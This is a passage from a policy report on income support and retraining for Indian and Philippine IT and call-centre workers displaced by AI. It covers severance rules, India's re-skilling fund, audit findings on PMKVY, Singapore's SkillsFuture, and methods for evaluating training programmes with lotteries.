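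The Indian government's *Labour Reforms & IT Sector* (2025) promotes the re-skilling fund as a source of "retraining opportunities in emerging technologies" for IT staff who lose their jobs to automation. In practice, the fund gives workers a small cash payment that they can spend on anything. The employer deposits 15 days' wages within ten days of the dismissal, and the government passes the money to the worker within 45 days. The payment would nearly cover the ₹20,000 fee assumed for the tester's course, but only about 6% of the full cost including her lost earnings.

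The start date of India's worker re-skilling fund depends on where a worker is employed. The central government set up its fund on 8 May 2026, according to Taxmann's *Govt. Establishes Worker Re-skilling Fund Under IR Code* (2026). According to PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that analyses legislation, the central rules cover employers such as railways, banks and mines, while state governments are responsible for ordinary private firms. Maharashtra, which includes Pune and Mumbai, has its own 2026 rules, and its labour minister described the payments on 2 December, according to IANS's *Retrenched workers to receive reskilling funds within 45 days* (2026). Karnataka, which includes Bengaluru, published draft rules with a similar fund early in the year. Legal 500, a guide to law firms, still listed the final version as awaited after the central rules came out, so a Bengaluru engineer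 would need to check whether it is now in force.

Software engineers probably qualify for all of this if they don't manage people. The Code covers technical and clerical staff at any salary, but excludes managers, and supervisors who earn more than ₹18,000 a month. Deccan Herald reported that a court had already ruled, under the older law, that engineers without supervisory duties counted as workers, although the industry had argued otherwise. Team leaders and project managers usually have to rely on their contracts, and TCS cut these grades most.

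The compensation and the fund payment both depend on the employer ending the job, so anyone asked to resign should first work out what they would be legally owed if dismissed.

Back-office staff have started to test the new system. *CorroHealth Mass Lay Off* (Jennath, 2026) covers a dispute at CorroHealth Infotech, which does administrative work for hospitals. After a mass layoff there, the Kerala High Court told the company, its employees and the state in July 2026 to try conciliation under the Code.

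India also has an unemployment allowance, but according to Outlook Money it is only for members of Employees' State Insurance, a scheme for lower-paid staff. The scheme's pay limit has been ₹21,000 a month since 2017, and even a much higher limit would exclude the tester. A junior call-centre agent may qualify and receive about half of her insured pay for three months.

### How the Philippines compares

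The Philippine Labor Code is more generous with severance than the Indian one and, unlike it, varies the amount by the reason for the job cut. An employer who cuts a job because of redundancy or "labor-saving devices" owes at least one month's pay for every year of service. An employer who cuts jobs to prevent losses owes half a month's pay per year. The minimum in either case is one month's pay.

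An agent with four years' service would get four months' pay if the firm cited automation as the reason for laying her off, and two months' pay if it cited losses. In India, she would get about one and a quarter months' pay from compensation and the re-skilling fund together, assuming half her pay counted as wages. She would not have worked long enough to qualify for gratuity.

The Philippine rule gives employers a financial reason not to attribute layoffs to AI. A call centre that loses a client to a chatbot can try to present the layoffs as a way to prevent losses, which would halve the severance it owes. Workers suspended on "floating status" get neither wages nor severance. Requiring the same severance for every reason would remove the incentive, and so would shortening the suspension.

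The Philippine social security system also pays an unemployment benefit of half the insured salary for up to two months, which is enough time to look for a similar job but not to train for a different one.

### Whether income support should come first

In *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls for a new US unemployment programme to make job loss less frightening. The best argument for funding income support before retraining courses is that cash helps people even when planners are wrong about where the jobs will be. If banks stop hiring analysts, a course for analysts fails, but a benefit still pays for food and rent. Cash also lets people without savings take a course they would otherwise turn down.

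Advocates of training reply that when a benefit ends, the worker has the same skills as before. In the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, Will Raderman also supports stronger unemployment insurance, but he points to newer research on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which found that trained workers moved to better-paid industries and often to other regions. He wants governments to fund many kinds of training and move money away from those that fail. The Trade Adjustment Assistance research supports his case only for courses that lead to jobs with vacancies.

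In their Wall Street Journal article *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm oppose expanding either and warn that such programmes could leave millions idle. The risk is real for a benefit that stops when someone finds work. Wage insurance starts when they take a new job, and it shortened the time Americans spent out of work.

Where a government can't afford both at once, income support seems the better first investment for India and the Philippines, because their existing benefits run out before most courses end. The worker should keep the benefit if she enrols on a course but shouldn't have to enrol to get it. The cost depends mostly on how many people lose their jobs:

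contribution as a share of pay = share of staff laid off each year × share of pay replaced × length of benefit in years

If 2% of staff lose their jobs each year, the share TCS planned to cut in 2025, a benefit of half pay for six months would cost 0.5% of the industry's wage bill. If 10% lose them, it would cost 2.5%, just as firms were losing clients. The fund would therefore have to build up reserves while layoffs are still low.

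## Running a national programme and checking that it works

India would need years to build up such a fund, and so far its government has mostly promised training instead of income. It plans to train very large numbers of people, as India has done before, but nobody knows how many of those trained earlier found work because of it.

### What the government has promised

NITI Aayog proposed an India AI Talent Mission in the same document as its job scenarios. Ministries, industry bodies and universities already run AI courses with little connection to each other, and the mission would bring these courses under one authority. It would teach AI at every level of education, attract researchers from abroad and build a "skilling engine" for people who already have jobs. The existing IndiaAI Mission would supply open data and computing power.

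The proposal spends several paragraphs on students and returning researchers but only two sentences on retraining the current technology workforce. It suggests flexible master's and doctoral programmes in AI, which would suit a developer with a good degree far better than a first-line support agent. It also suggests basic AI courses through existing national schemes, including PMKVY, which the national auditor has since severely criticised.

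The mission still seems to be only a proposal. In early 2026, The Secretariat's *The Tech Footprint* treated it as something New Delhi had yet to plan, and there has been no sign of formal approval since.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a more specific promise in his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2026. Xinhua's *India's Modi announces nationwide AI-skilling program on 80th Independence Day* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had decided to train 10 million young people in AI skills within a year. In the softer translation in The Pioneer's *Modi unveils AI skilling push for one crore youth* (2026), the government "will work to provide" the training. Neither report explains what counts as training or who will pay. Because the promise is to young people, it may leave out many of the experienced testers and support staff who are losing their jobs now.

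Much of the training would probably go through programmes that already exist. FutureSkills Prime, an online platform run by the government and Nasscom, teaches AI and other new technologies to students and IT staff. In 2025 the government reported that more than 1.8 million people had signed up and about 340,000 of them, fewer than one in five, had completed a course.

Technology companies back other courses. Rediff's *NSDC And AWS Launch Major Cloud And AI Skilling Initiative* (2026) describes a scheme by Amazon's cloud business and the National Skill Development Corporation, which the government part-owns. It will give 150,000 people a basic course in AI and cloud computing, but only 10,000 will get training that prepares them for a job. Rana's *UP Government Partners With IBM To Provide Free Professional AI Training* (2026) reports a similar agreement between IBM and the state of Uttar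 Pradesh, also for 150,000 people. India would need 67 schemes of that size to reach 10 million. An earlier programme with Microsoft enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates in virtual internships, but NITI Aayog says few completed them.

The government also pays for a much smaller group to study AI in depth. The IndiaAI Mission's fellowships are for 500 doctoral, 5,000 postgraduate and 8,000 undergraduate students, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reported that 686 had been awarded, about 5% of the 13,500 total.

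### What 10 million places would cost

Training 10 million people would cost $130 billion at $13,000 each, the average cost of the American programmes in Anthropic's review. That is more than half of what India's technology industry exports in a year. An equivalent course would cost much less in India because wages are lower, but even at a tenth of the American price, the total would be $13 billion. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion, or about ₹10,400 for each of the 10 million people, and much of it is for computers.

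Instructors would be as hard to find as money. If each instructor teaches a 15-week course to three groups of 25 people a year, 10 million trainees would need about 133,000 instructors. The promise can therefore only mean short courses, most of them online.

The government could spend the same money on fewer people. If 2% of the industry's 5.95 million workers lost their jobs in a year, the share of its workforce that TCS set out to cut in 2025, 119,000 people would be displaced. The hypothetical course for business analysts described earlier cost ₹300,000, including lost wages, so providing it to all of them would take ₹35.7 billion. The same sum would buy 10 million young people courses worth ₹3,570 each. The longer course makes sense only for as many people as employers will hire, so the government couldn't usefully spend all the money that way, but it could afford serious retraining for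 every displaced worker with a realistic job to move into.

### What short courses can do

A short course can teach people to use an AI tool in their current jobs. An accounts clerk might learn in two days to use a model to match invoices to payments and to check for its mistakes. Short courses can also help people find out cheaply whether they like technical work, and help providers choose applicants for longer training.

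Short online courses are unlikely to prepare many people for a new occupation. The programmes with large gains in randomised trials lasted months and included help with finding a job. Most students also drop out of short online courses. If India's 10 million people finished at the 3% rate of Harvard's and MIT's free courses, 300,000 would complete one. At the FutureSkills Prime rate, about 1.8 million would.

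A ₹1,000 course whose benefit lasts four years would repay its cost if the average gain were about ₹270 a year. But a planner who justifies 10 million places on that basis has to accept that most of those people will be no better protected from losing their jobs.

### What went wrong with mass training before

Between 2015 and 2022 the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), India's main public scheme for short vocational courses, trained 13.7 million people and certified 11 million of them. It spent ₹92.6 billion, or about ₹6,800 per trainee. It trained roughly 2 million people a year, so the new promise requires five times the pace. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025) examined central records and the scheme's work in eight states.

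About half of the certificates involved little or no training. An assessor tested people on skills they already had, sometimes after an orientation of up to 80 hours. Such a certificate can help experienced workers prove what they can do, but it doesn't give them new skills. In June 2018 the committee in charge cut the central target for proper courses from 3.95 million people to about 3 million and raised the target for the cheaper certificates from 4 million to 6.8 million. The original plan for courses would have needed another ₹66 billion. The ministry replied that it also wanted to reach India's many uncertified workers, and that it later raised the target for courses again.

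The table shows how many people found work after the proper courses.

| Phase | Certified | Placed in work | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 1.33 million | 0.22 million | 17% |
| 2016–20 | 4.04 million | 2.06 million | 51% |
| 2021–22 | 0.25 million | 0.03 million | 13% |
| Total | 5.61 million | 2.32 million | 41% |

These rates leave out anyone who dropped out or failed the assessment, and they include self-employment, for which a trainee's own letter was enough evidence. About 233,000 of the placements, a tenth of the total, were as self-employed tailors. Some of these tailors may have gained a lot, as women did in the randomised trial of a tailoring course in Delhi, but a letter isn't proof of that.

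The ministry blamed the pandemic for the low rates, but that doesn't explain the 17% rate in 2015–16. In 2022 it had told the National Skill Development Corporation that the main cause was choosing courses without studying what employers needed. Of the 586 largest course providers, 114 each placed fewer than a tenth of the people they certified, and together they placed about 20,000 out of 588,000.

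The auditors checked some placement papers in Kerala with the three companies named in them. Two training providers had claimed 49 placements, and the companies confirmed five. The state blacklisted the providers and recovered ₹2.2 million. In Bihar, three of the ten training centres the auditors visited had closed. The state paid a first instalment of ₹572,000 for courses at one of them after the auditors had reported it shut.

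Under one part of the scheme, leading employers could certify their own experienced staff without a course. One company, Neelima Moving Pictures, certified 33,493 people as its employees in 2020, although its LinkedIn page listed two to ten employees. The evidence from a cultural society in Jaipur included a press report of an event on 31 February. The ministry attributed duplicate photographs to human error and said it had paid each candidate only once.

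Poor records made it impossible to find out how trainees had fared. For 94.5% of 9.6 million participants, the bank account field was blank or filled with zeros or similar entries. The auditors emailed 4,330 certificate holders and got 171 replies, 131 of which came from a single address or from the training providers' addresses.

The fourth phase, which began in 2023, checks identities against India's biometric identity system and is meant to track people for a year after they get a certificate. But it no longer counts placement as an outcome. The auditors did not examine how this phase works in practice, so some of these faults may have been fixed. The pressure that led to them remains, because a target of 10 million people in one year again rewards whoever can issue certificates fastest.

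### Singapore after ten years

Singapore has subsidised adult training through its SkillsFuture programme since 2015. Citizens get a credit to spend on approved courses, and the government also pays part of the fees. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *We Learn for Life Together* (2026) reports that the number of people in subsidised training rose from 370,000 in 2015 to more than 600,000 in 2025, while the number of employers sending staff on courses nearly doubled to 23,000. About a fifth of the workforce trains each year, according to Workforce Singapore (2025).

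Far fewer people take courses that could change their careers. The figures in the table come from SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026).

| Type of participation | People |
|---|---|
| Any subsidised training in 2025 | 606,000 |
| Courses aimed directly at employability in 2025 | 123,000 |
| Allowance for long full-time courses in 2025 | 5,300 |
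| Completed a career transition course, June 2022 to June 2025 | 15,000 |

The last row is about 5,000 people a year, or less than 1% of everyone in training. At the same rate, fewer than 100,000 of India's 10 million would complete a course designed for changing careers.

Generous subsidies didn't quickly draw older workers into training. In May 2024 Singapore gave everyone aged 40 or over another S$4,000 to spend on courses with good job prospects. About a year later, only 28,000 of the 2.1 million people eligible had used it, according to People Matters. Deadlines had more effect. Use of a different credit jumped in December 2025, just before it expired. But people in a hurry to spend a credit may not choose the course that would help them most.

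SkillsFuture Singapore reports that 51% of the 15,000 people who completed a career transition course found a new role or job within six months. It doesn't report how many similar people changed jobs without a course, so this could be a very good result or an ordinary one. Among trainees surveyed, 73% thought training had improved their work, but people tend to think well of a course they chose and finished.

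India could benefit from copying two of Singapore's practices. Singapore recently tightened its course approval to make providers design courses with employers. It also sets no target for how many workers train in AI, according to TechEdt's *Singapore sees strong uptake in AI training*, so officials have less reason to fill places just to raise the total.

### Nasscom's request for help with retraining

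India's technology companies want the government to support training inside firms. Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nasscom asked for an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme", initially for three years. The scheme would help firms develop and sell AI services from India, including services charged by usage or results.

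Nasscom argues that firms have to pay for retraining and new products before they earn anything from them. Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth* adds that smaller firms find it harder to raise the money, hire specialists and release staff from client work. Nasscom wants the scheme to link courses to "supervised project deployment", so existing staff can move into new roles and beginners can gain practical experience. It also suggests shared technical facilities for small companies.

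The supervised projects are the best part of the proposal, because they would replace some of the practice that beginners have lost. The weakness is that Nasscom's larger members already train people at their own expense. Infosys had trained about 250,000 employees in generative AI by April 2024. A subsidy of ₹10,000 for each of them would have cost ₹2.5 billion without training any more people.

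The government could reduce this waste by limiting the money to small firms and paying only for staff who are doing a different job a year later. If more firms apply than the budget can cover, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many staff are retrained at the firms it picks and the firms it turns down. The scheme was still among the industry's budget requests on 3 December, according to Business Today's *Union Budget 2027* (2026), and the government will probably respond in the February budget.

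### Why 70% in work can mean very little

In the United States, about 70% of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving the programme. Jacobs and Canedy note that there is no control group to compare this figure with. About 84% of the participants in their own data were unemployed when they joined, so comparing employment before and after would suggest that the programme raised it by more than 50 percentage points.

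Suppose provider A holds a lottery among 2,000 people like these and offers places to 1,000. A year later, 700 of the winners have jobs, but so do 675 of the losers. The offer put 25 more people in work, a gain of 2.5 percentage points, which is about the average in the American trials. Provider B works with laid-off support agents in a town with few employers, and its results look much worse at first.

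| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners in work after a year | 700 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Lottery losers in work after a year | 675 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |
| Jobs the programme added | 25 | 100 |
| Cost per job reported, at ₹20,000 a place | ₹28,600 | ₹44,400 |
| Cost per job added | ₹800,000 | ₹200,000 |

A government that ranks providers by placement rate will expand provider A and close provider B, although B adds four times as many jobs for the same money. Providers will also learn not to admit people like those in B's town, because they lower the rate.

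### How to measure the gain

A planner has to prepare the comparison before anyone enrols.

1. **Choose the outcome and publish it.** A good choice is average monthly earnings two years after the offer of a place, with formal jobs reported separately. Publishing it makes it harder to switch later to a more flattering figure.
2. **Count everyone who was offered a place.** Suppose 1,000 people enrol, 600 finish, the provider can reach 300 of them and 210 of those have jobs. The provider can advertise a rate of 70%, but all it knows is that the rate for the whole group lies between 21% and 91%.
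3. **Hold back a comparison group by lottery.** When applicants outnumber places, a lottery is also a fair way to choose. If the government has promised a place to everyone, half can start a year later, though the comparison ends when they do. A programme that wants a longer comparison can give the losers other help, such as a job adviser, and measure how much the course adds to that.
4. **Use records that the provider doesn't control.** Provident fund contributions show who has a formal job and roughly what it pays. They miss informal work and most self-employment, so the government also needs to survey a random sample of winners and losers.
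5. **Follow earnings for at least four years.** Since pay can dip at first and gains can fade later, early results can identify a course that nobody finishes, but not whether the course is worth its cost.
6. **Decide beforehand what each result will lead to.** For example, the government might commit to expanding a course only if the measured gain would repay its cost before the new job is likely to end.

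Group size matters as much as the lottery. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, if 70% of the winners end up in work.

| Real effect on employment | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 350 |
| 5 points | about 1,400 |
| 3 points | about 3,800 |
| 2 points | about 8,400 |

If only half the people who win a place attend, the effect of the offer halves, and the groups have to be about four times as large to detect it. A single provider will rarely have enough trainees to detect an ordinary gain, so small trials will often find no effect even where a course works. A national programme has enough people to test several courses at once.

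Even a national programme can't measure the effect of a very cheap course on pay. The ₹1,000 course needs to raise earnings by only about ₹22 a month. If people's monthly pay typically differs from the average by ₹15,000, a trial would need about 7 million people in each group to detect that increase. For short courses, it is better to give people a real task three months later, such as finding the errors in an AI-written report, and test whether they do it better than people still waiting for a place. The government can't turn anyone away from a free online course, but it can send personal invitations and offer a coach to a random half of the people it wants to reach, and compare the two halves.

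The government can test whether trainees take jobs from other people by training a large share of displaced workers in some cities, chosen at random, and a small share in others, then checking whether untrained workers do worse where more people trained. A lottery within one city can't show this. Bruno Crépon and colleagues used a similar design to test job-search help for young graduates in France. The graduates who got help were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce.

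### Warning signs

Most programmes will never have a trial, and trials of the others take years to produce results. In the meantime, a planner can watch for the signs in the table.

| Warning sign | What may be happening | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The programme reports certificates, not jobs | Assessors are certifying skills that people already had | Hours of teaching, and earnings a year later |
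| Providers earn most of their fee at enrolment | Classes are half empty or don't exist | Surprise visits, and calls to a sample of trainees |
| Nearly everyone gets a job | Employers had already chosen the trainees | How many had a job offer before the course |
| The rate covers only people who replied | People without work didn't answer | Results as a share of everyone who enrolled |
| The target changes halfway through | The programme was missing the old one | Results against the original target |

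A public training scheme can report a perfect placement rate without creating any jobs, even if employers report honestly. TCS planned to hire 25,000 graduates in FY27 and already trains its recruits. If a public scheme paid for that training, it could report 25,000 trainees and 25,000 jobs, all of which TCS had already planned to fill.

The way the government pays providers needs the most care. In PMKVY's second phase, a provider received 50% of its fee when a trainee enrolled, 30% when the trainee got a certificate and 20% for placement. A provider charging ₹20,000 per trainee could certify 100 people, find none of them a job and still collect ₹1.6 million of a possible ₹2 million. But if the government paid only for placements, small providers couldn't afford to wait for their money, and all providers would have more reason to pick the strongest applicants or forge papers, as the two in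 Kerala did for just the last 20%.

A better contract might pay a quarter of the fee at enrolment, another quarter on completion and the remaining half after six monthly provident fund contributions from a new employer. The last payment should be larger for people who have been out of work longest, so that providers have a reason to admit them. Even then, the government would pay for some jobs that trainees would have found anyway. It can set the fees more accurately once a lottery has shown how many of these jobs there are.
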